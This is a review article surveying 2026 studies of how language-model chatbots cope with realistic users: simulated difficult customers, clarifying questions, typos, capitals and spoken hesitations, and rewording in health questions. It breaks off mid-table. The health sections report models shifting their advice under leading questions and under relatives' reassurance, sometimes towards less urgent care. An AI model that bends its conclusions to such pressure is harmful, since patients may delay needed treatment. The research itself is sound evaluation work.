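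Sixteen annotators read 87 conversations and judged the simulated Persona Policies customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator. These judgments are a useful check on the classifier, although a simulator could type like a person and still make different decisions.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-4-31B on successful customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One copy trained only on conversations with the default simulator, and the other on a mixture that included Persona Policies users. Both copies had the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. Finally, 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents without knowing which was which.

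| Result with people | Default users only | Persona Policies added |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Tasks that participants thought were complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions by the agent | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The reported 23% gain in task success is relative. The absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points, from 29.5% to 36.4%. By a rough calculation that treats the chats as independent, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two agents were equally good. The researchers also compared the agents task by task and found that the odds of success about doubled. The result is promising, but a larger trial could easily find a much smaller effect.

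The participants' difficult behaviour was not entirely spontaneous either. At each turn, software could show them one cooperative and one resistant way to continue, such as giving a postcode or asking why the agent needed it. The setup was the same for both agents, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates may not apply to ordinary customers.

A simulated test, unlike the live study, included the original Gemma model with only a prompt. It used four kinds of deliberately difficult customer, with 40 retail tasks each. The original model completed 29 of the 160 tasks, the copy trained on default users 34, and the copy trained with Persona Policies 40. Five of the six additional successes over default training came with confused customers, and there was no gain with impatient customers. The original model had succeeded 65% of the time with the ordinary simulator, so difficult customers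 lowered its success rate by about 47 percentage points. The best training recovered only about 7 of those points.

### Learning which questions to ask

A more direct approach is to reward an assistant for finding out what the user left unsaid. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generation. For each practice task, a language model removed between 1 and 15 details from a detailed description of a photograph and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. Its reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in its final description.

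The researchers trained one assistant with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who stopped at a random point. The impatient user's chance of stopping rose as the conversation went on but did not depend on how good the questions were. When the limit was ten questions, this user answered five or fewer about 35% of the time.

In tests with a patient simulated user, the untrained model recovered 28% of the missing details, the assistant trained with patient users recovered 78%, and the one trained with impatient users recovered 76%. When they could not ask questions, all three recovered less than 20%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better questions. Training with impatient users had no clear benefit over training with patient ones, even in tests with an impatient simulated user, where the two assistants recovered 66% and 69% respectively.

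For this reason, Pranav M R and colleagues used the assistant trained with patient users in their study with people. The 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, asked for a matching image and answered questions until they wanted to stop, up to a limit of 15. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. Even so, the trained assistant's questions improved the match between the generated image and the photograph about twice as much, and its rounds were about a minute and a half shorter.

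The simulated impatience could not have predicted this drop in answers, because it counted down regardless of what the assistant did. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated what matters, so their patience would depend on how much useful information they have left to give. However, the trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers to them, so some participants may have tired sooner. In either case, a realistic simulator would need patience that responds to the assistant's behaviour.

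This is some of the best evidence from human participants that training can improve how an assistant deals with missing information. But the comparison was with the same small model under the same prompts, and a larger prompted model might ask equally good questions. The participants were also paid and promised a bonus for a good match, so the study provides little evidence about users who don't care whether the result is right.

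### Whether the practice users have to be difficult

The strongest evidence against training on unclear users comes from *Not Every User Says It All* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained small Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning and made some simulated users harder to understand by replacing random sentences in their messages with "[inaudible]". The users' knowledge and goals stayed the same.

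The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Messages from "unclear" users were missing about 40% of their sentences.

| Training | τ²-bench, clear users | τ²-bench, unclear users | ToolWOZ, clear users | ToolWOZ, unclear users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With clear users | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
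| With unclear users | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training helped agents deal with unclear users, but training only with clear users helped about as much. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with unclear users scored 7 points lower with clear users than the agent trained with clear ones, and 9 points lower in a version that deleted 20% of sentences. Any gains from mixing clear and unclear users in training, or from making the users gradually less clear, were no larger than the variation between runs.

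Bao and colleagues also tested a prompt on ToolWOZ that told the agent the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agent then asked for information five times as often after a deletion, but its success rate with unclear users rose by only 1.9 points without training and fell by 1.2 points with it. Reinforcement learning had added 16.8 points. This supports the claim that training can raise success rates when a simple instruction cannot, at least for small models, but not the claim that the practice users have to be difficult.

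A more precise form of training did help, and it made much more difference than how clear the users were in practice. The standard method gives every reply in a conversation the same credit for the outcome, so a good question in a failed booking counts as a mistake. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep hidden notes on what the task required and what was still missing. The training then compared replies from different attempts in which the notes described the same situation. On ToolWOZ, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success with unclear users to 81.5% after practice with unclear users and 80.8% after practice with clear ones.

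These experiments covered only one kind of difficulty, and the agent could see from the marker that something was missing. A real customer who forgets to mention an allergy gives no such sign. Practice with difficult users might be more useful when the agent has to notice without a marker that something is missing.

### The simulator's quirks

A chatbot trained with a simulated user may also learn to suit that simulator rather than real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT models.

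The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. With a new simulator based on other real messages, it scored 73.0, while the assistant trained on realistic users scored 82.8. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants side by side on writing tasks. People preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained on realistic users in 58.1%.

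Using a larger simulator produced better assistants when the simulator was fine-tuned on real messages, but not when it was a model role-playing a user. A developer who has a powerful model play the customer could therefore see large gains in testing that disappear when the public uses the assistant.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that practice with a realistic simulated user also helps agents with unfamiliar simulators. They built their simulator from human conversations and trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, including shifting requirements and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points across eight sets of tasks and nine new simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The researchers did not test the agents with people, so the agents might still have learned habits that suit simulated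 users in general rather than people.

### Costs, side effects and new models

Even if training works, a developer has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Each candidate program in the Persona Policies search needed 25 to 50 simulated conversations, so 70 rounds would take between 1,750 and 3,500, before any training of the agent. That is affordable at the few cents per conversation that Laban and Hayashi paid. Real conversations to compare with are harder to get. The Persona Policies researchers had nearly 500 for customer service, while a restaurant launching its first chatbot has none.

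Training can also damage a model's existing abilities. Bao and colleagues' smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, succeeded with clear users on 41.2% of τ²-bench tasks before training and 34.3% after practice with users whose messages were missing about 20% of their sentences, although its results on that benchmark were noisy. But the assistant trained on realistic users in the experiment with 283 people became better at engaging with users and showed no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness on a separate benchmark. A developer would have to check for such losses after every training run, including with clear users.

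When a better model comes out, the developer can reuse the practice conversations and the simulated users, but has to repeat the training and the checks because the fine-tuned weights belong to the old model. The developer may be tempted to skip the training if the new model's general improvement is larger than the gain from fine-tuning the old one. On the test by He and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each improved on their predecessors by more than the 6.9 points that Persona Policies added in its test with people. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but they show why the advantage from a small training gain may not last long.

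The company that makes the model could instead include realistic users in its general training, which would benefit every developer who prompts it. This would suit both sides of the argument, since the case for prompting already depends on what the model learned in training. The two sides would still disagree about unusual groups of users. For example, a clinic whose patients mostly dictate in a second language might need its own training data, because the company may never have included anyone like them.

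## Whether typos, capitals and spoken hesitations change the answer

In tests from 2026, missing capitals, missing punctuation and the occasional "um" made little difference to models' answers. Typos did more harm, and how much depended on the model, the task and which words were misspelled. If ordinary models already cope with messy input, developers have less reason to train their own models to handle it.

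### Recognizing what a user wants

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 500 messages to a voice assistant from the MASSIVE dataset, first as written and then with four alterations. The prompt listed 60 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music, and the model had to name the one that fitted the message. The paper focuses on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unaltered messages right.

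Converting the messages to lower case did not change these models' accuracy. Removing punctuation changed it by an average of 0.24 points, and the sign of the figure suggests a slight gain. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most.

The zero for lower case is less informative than it looks, because the change probably left the messages as they were. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes MASSIVE's messages as clean and already in lower case. Spoken commands may not contain much punctuation to remove either.

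Typos lowered scores the most, and their effect varied widely between models. The last column below is the clean score minus the loss.

| Model | Clean | Loss from typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

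Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score of all the models, but its score fell about nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's when words were damaged, and it finished slightly behind. A clean test measures whether a model can match a well-spelled message to the right label, but not whether it can work out what a damaged word was, so two models can differ greatly in that skill without a matching difference in their clean scores.

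Both Qwen models have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap. The cause is presumably something in their training, but Ganesh and colleagues do not identify it. Near-ties between labels may also contribute. More than half of the 41 models confused "play music" with "music query" more often than any other pair, and when a model rates the right label only slightly more likely than another, a small change to the input can change its answer.

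The DeepSeek model reasons before it answers, and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output. A smaller DeepSeek model ran out of tokens before answering anything, so the limit may also have contributed to the larger one's losses. Ganesh and colleagues also generated only one random set of typos. A ten-point gap over 500 messages is too large to be luck, but with another set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might easily have lost 3 points instead of 1.3.

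### Typing and talking

A model can often recognize a user's intent when a word or two is missing, but such errors matter more in tasks where every detail counts. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, altered arithmetic problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions in 17 ways. Although the title mentions agents, every test was a single question, with no conversation or tools.

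Six alterations imitate typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or missing the space bar, but leave numbers unchanged. The other eleven imitate dictated questions, with hesitations, homophones, and wording that dictation software has tidied up or condensed. A language model wrote the dictated versions, so they lack the mistakes that speech recognition makes with real voices. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question in its original and altered forms.

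On the clean questions, the models averaged 71.8% in arithmetic and 69.9% in programming. The table shows how many percentage points those scores changed under some of the alterations. It also shows the average change across all six tests, relative to the clean scores.

| Alteration | Arithmetic | Programming | All tests (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space missing between two words | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.9% |
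| Adjacent letters swapped | −1.9 | −1.1 | −2.8% |
| Neighbouring key hit | −4.2 | −1.5 | −5.0% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | −2.2 | −4.5 | −2.7% |
| Fillers added to the written question | −3.4 | −3.0 | −4.4% |
| Careful speech | −2.6 | −1.5 | −4.1% |
| Casual speech | −5.7 | −6.2 | −7.4% |
| Casual speech with fillers removed | −6.2 | −6.7 | −7.6% |
| Casual speech condensed by a model | −26.3 | −14.4 | −24.1% |

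Homophones and dropped articles or prepositions lowered performance by less than half a percent. Removing capitals and punctuation also did little harm here. This is better evidence than the zero effect on MASSIVE, because these questions had capitals and punctuation to remove.

Typing errors did little harm until they affected about 12% of the words. Accuracy then fell quickly, and arithmetic scores dropped by 30 to 40 points once every word contained an error. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one in each of 50%, presumably because a word with one wrong letter is still recognizable.

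Fillers explain only part of the cost of casual speech. Adding them to a written question lowered accuracy, but deleting them from a casual spoken question recovered nothing. To find out what else was wrong, Hu and colleagues examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in writing but not in casual speech. None of the failures came from faulty arithmetic. In 11 cases the model had misread how the facts fitted together, and in 5 it had lost track of the final question. (In 3 others, the rewriting had changed the problem.)

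One problem involved two DVDs that could each be played 1,000 times before breaking and had already been played 356 and 135 times. The model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 remaining plays from the written version. The spoken version gave the same facts in one long chain of clauses, and the model applied a single limit to both discs together, getting 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. A booking chatbot could make a similar mistake with "so there's four of us and, um, my sister and her husband", which might mean four people or six.

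Condensing the spoken question did by far the most harm, partly because it sometimes changed the question. Only 73% of the condensed versions kept the original meaning, according to a model acting as judge, and the relative loss on those was 14.9%, compared with 24.1% across all condensed versions. Zhang and Yu's rewriting of customers' messages also risked changing their meaning.

### Programming and broken-up tokens

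Casual speech lowered programming scores more than arithmetic scores, but one model accounts for most of the difference. Qwen3-8B lost 20.3 points in programming, which implies that the other four models lost only about 3 on average. Condensed speech lowered arithmetic scores far more than programming scores. These results therefore don't show that code generation is generally the most fragile task.

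Hu and colleagues suggest that fillers and false starts break up the exact specification in a coding question, where a small misunderstanding can make the whole program fail. They did not test this explanation, but they did measure, across all the tasks, the share of a question's original tokens that survived each alteration. The more tokens survived, the smaller the loss, with a correlation of 0.79.

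Even that finding does not show that broken tokens cause the harm, because condensing a question removes information as well as tokens. When typing errors changed the same share of characters, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by only 2.4, although a swap can also break a word into unfamiliar pieces. Keeping the original letters may matter more than keeping the tokens intact.

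*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the token explanation more directly by comparing typos with harmless padding that lengthened the prompt by the same amount. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors, too small a difference to rule out chance. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, which fragmented words just as much. Across a larger set of examples, fragmentation predicted which correct answers would turn wrong. Fragmentation is probably part of the cause, but the controlled comparison is weak evidence that it is the main one.

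### Larger models, reasoning and training

Zhu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 (2026). Newer models have since overtaken both. The scores below are averages over four reasoning tests, with a typo in 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
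| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

These losses are much larger than those Hu and colleagues found. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues apparently let typos fall on numbers, while Hu and colleagues did not. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominate the failures in arithmetic. Swapping the digits of "16" produces "61", which still looks like a valid number. This would explain why, for all four of their main open models, swaps did more harm than neighbouring-key errors in arithmetic but less in a reading test. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, swaps did less harm in arithmetic too.

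The sizes of these effects are also unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points to neighbouring-key errors in the main arithmetic test but 5 in the comparison with padding, at the same error rate. Fillers changed the open models' scores by less than 2 points in the main tests, whereas Hu and colleagues found a modest loss, probably because they inserted a filler every four tokens.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps with typos. Hu and colleagues found that it reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8, but barely helped with casual speech. GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3). The Qwen result is based on 164 questions with intact numbers. Reasoning cannot restore a number that a typo has changed, which could explain why it didn't help GPT-5.4, but not why GPT-5.4 did worse with it.

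Larger models generally resist typos better. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's arithmetic score by 13 points, compared with 28 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) covers decision models, which choose from a list of options instead of writing a reply. Heavy typos changed 16% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% for one with 9 billion. But *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and resistance to typos among small open models from different makers. Size seems to help when models are otherwise similar, which is seldom true of models from different makers.

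Training models to handle noisy text has had mixed results. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to keep giving its own correct answers when the questions were altered. The stronger of two training settings raised its score on casual speech from 57.2% to 58.3%, but lowered its score on clean text from 60.9% to 58.0%. The gentler setting preserved the clean-text score but did not improve the casual-speech score. Brom and Weigang had more success with a small decision model. Training it with noise made it more accurate on noisy text without reducing its accuracy on clean text. Their model only had to pick an option, which may be easier to make robust than working through a problem.

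### Messages in all capitals

Results for lower-cased text may not apply to text in all capitals, because long passages of capitals are rarer than lower case in ordinary text and often break into more tokens. Dillitzer and colleagues capitalized entire inputs to seven open models that answer without reasoning, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

Scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, changed by anywhere from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.5. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the range was wider, from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.6. The ARC scores move in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies roughly 117 questions, so the largest loss was only about seven answers. That loss also came from the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters.

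Capitals had a much larger effect when they singled out one part of the text. Capitalizing only the correct answer and putting everything else in lower case raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 29.6% to 44.4%. This shows that selective capitals can change which answer a model chooses, although the technique isn't useful in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. If a customer writes "anything except FRIDAY", the capitals could make a chatbot more likely to choose Friday.

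Dillitzer and colleagues argue that a reasoning stage protects models from these effects. Their two reasoning models did score nearly the same however the text was capitalized, but their MMLU-Pro scores were close to zero even with normal text (3.7% and 0.3%), which left little room for a drop. The researchers also measured attention before the models had begun to reason, so reasoning cannot have caused the smaller shifts they found there.

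No study appears to have directly tested whether models interpret all capitals as anger. The nearest evidence concerns speech. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models that take audio directly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 353 spoken tasks in neutral and frustrated versions. When the wording was frustrated, the models reported frustration in 40–75% of clips when asked about the speaker's tone, and their accuracy did not measurably change. When only the voice was frustrated, they reported frustration in at most 3.1% of clips, although human listeners judged the voice correctly 65.3% of the time. Accuracy again stayed about the same for seven of the eight models, but probably only because they did not detect the frustration.

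The tests of capitals are similarly ambiguous, because accuracy could stay stable whether a model detected anger and ignored it or detected none. A chatbot could also make the right booking for someone who left caps lock on but add an unnecessary apology. Testing for this would require comparing the tone of its replies to the same message in capitals and in ordinary type.

### How a model recovers a misspelled word

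A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the representation of every token using the tokens before it. Earlier research suggests that the first layers join the pieces of a word, the middle layers use the wider context, and the last layers prepare the next output token.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tested whether models could name a word from a definition containing typos, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that each model could already solve, then inserted a stray character into an important word. With one typo, Google's Gemma 2 still found the right word 86% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 95% at 27 billion.

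The researchers then looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that responded more strongly to typos than to correct words, including correct words split into the same number of pieces. All the models had many of these neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and most of the Llama and Qwen models had many in their late layers. When Gemma 2 recovered from a typo, more of these neurons were active about a fifth to two fifths of the way through its layers, where models are thought to start using the wider context.

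In "I need to see a doctro tomorrow", the early layers can assemble something close to "doctor" from the fragments of "doctro". The words "I need to see a" also make "doctor" likely, and the middle layers can combine the two clues.

Switching off the most typo-sensitive 0.5% of neurons lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not lower it. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the model evidently uses many of the same neurons to read all text rather than a separate set to correct typos. The method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

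Zhu and colleagues found further evidence that models use the fragments. When they reduced the models' attention to unusual tokens, arithmetic scores fell by up to 31 points. They also replaced parts of a model's internal processing of a misspelled question with the values from the clean version. Restoring only the attention pattern made most models worse, because the attention then went to the right positions but the tokens there were still wrong. Restoring both attention and tokens recovered 45–71% of the loss in three of the four models.

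### Details that context cannot restore

Recovery depends on what the user typed and on what the context makes likely. For each thing the user might have meant:

chance that the user meant it ∝ chance of typing this by mistake or on purpose × likelihood in context

For "doctro", only "doctor" scores well on both counts. A number is different, because a mistyped digit is still a digit. Suppose people mistype 2% of digits, hitting the key on either side equally often, and that 30% of bookings are for four people, 5% for five and 8% for six. If a customer types "table for 5", the chance that they meant five is

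(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.08) ≈ 0.93

Five is still the best guess, but about one in fourteen such bookings would be wrong, and no model could identify which ones from the message alone. Names and booking codes have the same problem. "Marin" may be a surname or a typo for "Martin", and a code with two characters swapped looks like any other code.

Models can recover from a typo that forms another valid word only if the context rules that word out. In tests by Hu and colleagues, models had little trouble with "2 pads of paper a weak", because only "week" makes sense there. But context doesn't help if someone hits J instead of H, the key next to it, and types "my son can't eat jam" instead of "ham", because both sentences make sense.

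Typos change fewer answers when a text has several clues to the right one, since typos that obscure one clue can leave another readable. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, heavy typos changed at most 3% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's decisions about medical descriptions with several clues, but 28% of its decisions on HANS, where a small difference in a sentence can reverse the answer.

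A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a typo has changed its answer, so a chatbot that checks details only when the model is unsure can miss these errors. Brom and Weigang found that a single typo could overturn a decision to which a model had given a probability of 0.9999. They also set confidence thresholds on clean text so that decisions above them would reach a target accuracy, but with ordinary typing noise, accuracy fell below the target. It is safer for the booking chatbot to read back the day, the name and the number of people every time.

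## Whether the way people describe symptoms changes health advice

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when and where to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Their messages contain the same typos and capitals as other messages, along with fear, hedging and guesses about which details matter. Rewording a message can change the advice even when the medical facts stay the same, but leaving out facts generally does more harm.

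### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts alone. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a summary of the case, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Simple code added typos, spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A language model made the other changes, swapping or removing the patient's gender or making the patient sound unsure or more dramatic.

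GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often advice about managing at home changed when the message was altered than between repeated runs of the original message.

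| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or informal wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column includes only cases where the researchers had a clinician's answer for comparison, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it. Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but the rise in advice to stay at home with typos was too small to rule out chance. Most of the changes from typos were apparently towards recommending more care.

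Overall accuracy did not change, so if about four more patients in a hundred were wrongly told to stay at home, a similar number must have been spared unnecessary care. This suggests that the alterations changed the kind of mistakes the models made more than the number. The two changes don't cancel out for patients, because an untreated emergency is usually much more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment. The researchers say they wanted to show that answers change, and do not claim that any particular change will reliably occur.

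The models made about 7% more errors for women than for men after the researchers added extra spaces. Under most alterations, they were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician.

A further test used about 1,300 cases from medical exams and dermatology, with a language model playing the patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.6% in conversations of several turns, and by almost as much (7.5%) when the models simply read the altered case description. The paper nonetheless concludes that conversation makes the problem worse.

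The losses were also strangely uniform, between 5% and 9% for every alteration, from adding exclamation marks to removing the patient's gender. Extra spaces led to a 9.1% loss in conversation, even though a simulated patient who answers questions in its own words would probably not reproduce them. Lower case led to a loss of about 7%, much more than in most tests outside medicine. Something common to all the altered versions may have contributed to the losses, so these figures are weaker evidence than the changes in advice.

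### When a changed answer is a mistake

Different advice for reworded symptoms is a fault only if the new wording carries no relevant information. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, an article in Science News, describes two people who gave GPT-4o the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek immediate care. It told the other, who reported a "terrible headache", to rest in a dark, quiet room.

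That advice could have been fatal, but the messages were not equivalent. A sudden, exceptionally severe headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was right to treat the word "suddenly" as important. But it should have asked the second person how the headache had started before suggesting rest.

Comparing models with clinicians on the same altered cases can help separate irrelevant wording from useful clues. If clinicians also change their advice, the rewording may have changed the case. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 800 original and altered cases from four models, including GPT-4, and from 36 medical students, three per case. On average, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models almost never recommended it and nearly always recommended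 tests or referrals.

The researchers concluded that changes of gender and style influenced the models more than the students. Their measure was mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case tells you about the answer to the altered one:

mutual information = sum of P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a and b are the two answers, each yes or no, and the sum covers all four combinations. A higher score is meant to indicate more stable decisions, but the score also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.14, while readers who recommend it in 40% of cases, both before and after the rewording, and change one answer in ten score about 0.51. The models in MedPerturb gave the same answer in nearly every case, so their low scores don't show that they were less stable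 than the students.

MedPerturb also included cases that GPT-4 had rewritten as a conversation or as a summary of one. When given summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' overall recommendations barely changed. If the summaries left out worrying details, the students were right to change their recommendations, and the models should have changed theirs too.

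*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, used more experienced readers and a better measure. It recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and took the majority view of three of them on each original case as the correct answer. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. With more colourful wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points.

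The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewording. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across two changes of gender and two of tone.

| | Whether to see a clinician | All three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.5 |
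| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −14.2 |

The physicians' near-zero change is largely due to case selection, because the researchers had removed the cases on which the majority changed their answer. The models' losses are more informative. They are good evidence that some models change their advice without a medical reason, although a rewording can alter a case without changing a yes-or-no decision. The losses varied widely between models, and a high score on the original cases did not guarantee stability. MedGemma started with the lowest accuracy and lost the least.

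In this study, rewording tended to make the models recommend more unnecessary care, whereas in *The Medium is the Message* it led to more advice to stay at home. The two studies used mostly different models, and the earlier one extracted recommendations from free-text replies while the later one asked for a decision on each question. Developers therefore can't assume that messy wording always shifts a chatbot's advice in the same direction, and telling the chatbot to be a little more cautious won't fix the problem.

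### Leading questions and reassuring relatives

Patients often ask questions that suggest the answer they expect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrasing affects eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in any of the health studies described here.

The researchers gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment both positively and negatively, as in "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether each reply implied that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the relevant outcome, or that its effect was uncertain. Both questions came with the same trials, so the conclusion should have been the same. A changed conclusion is therefore easier to call a mistake here than in the tests with reworded symptoms.

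| | Same positive wording twice | Positive and negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% |

The figures are the share of paired replies that had the same conclusion. Nearly a quarter of the pairs had different conclusions even when the wording was identical. Framing raised that share by about 3 percentage points for single questions and nearly 8 in conversations.

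The simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked for agreement, and finally thanked the model for a recommendation it might never have made. The gap generally widened as the pressure continued, although GPT-5.1 was an exception. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no detectable difference, which is reassuring for patients who don't know them. However, the test did not include misspellings or emotional language, and the models received the right documents without having to find them.

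Other people's opinions can also affect advice about symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes how Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change if family or friends had played down the symptoms, and it mostly changed to less urgent care.

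The odds ratio was 11.7, which would, for example, raise the chance of a changed recommendation from 10% to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6), but even the low end is a substantial effect. A relative's opinion is a poor reason to delay care for someone with dangerous symptoms, though it may contain some information, since the relative can see the patient.

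### Missing words and unrecognized terms

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi et al., 2026) compared the effects of typos, deleted words and homophones such as "heel" for "heal". Deleted words, unlike typos, leave a model no letters to work from. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller medical model, on recognizing the sentiment of a message, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about medical notes.

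In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. One summary of 72 results, 24 for each kind of error, separates the effects:

| Error | Improved or stable | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 | 9 | 0 |
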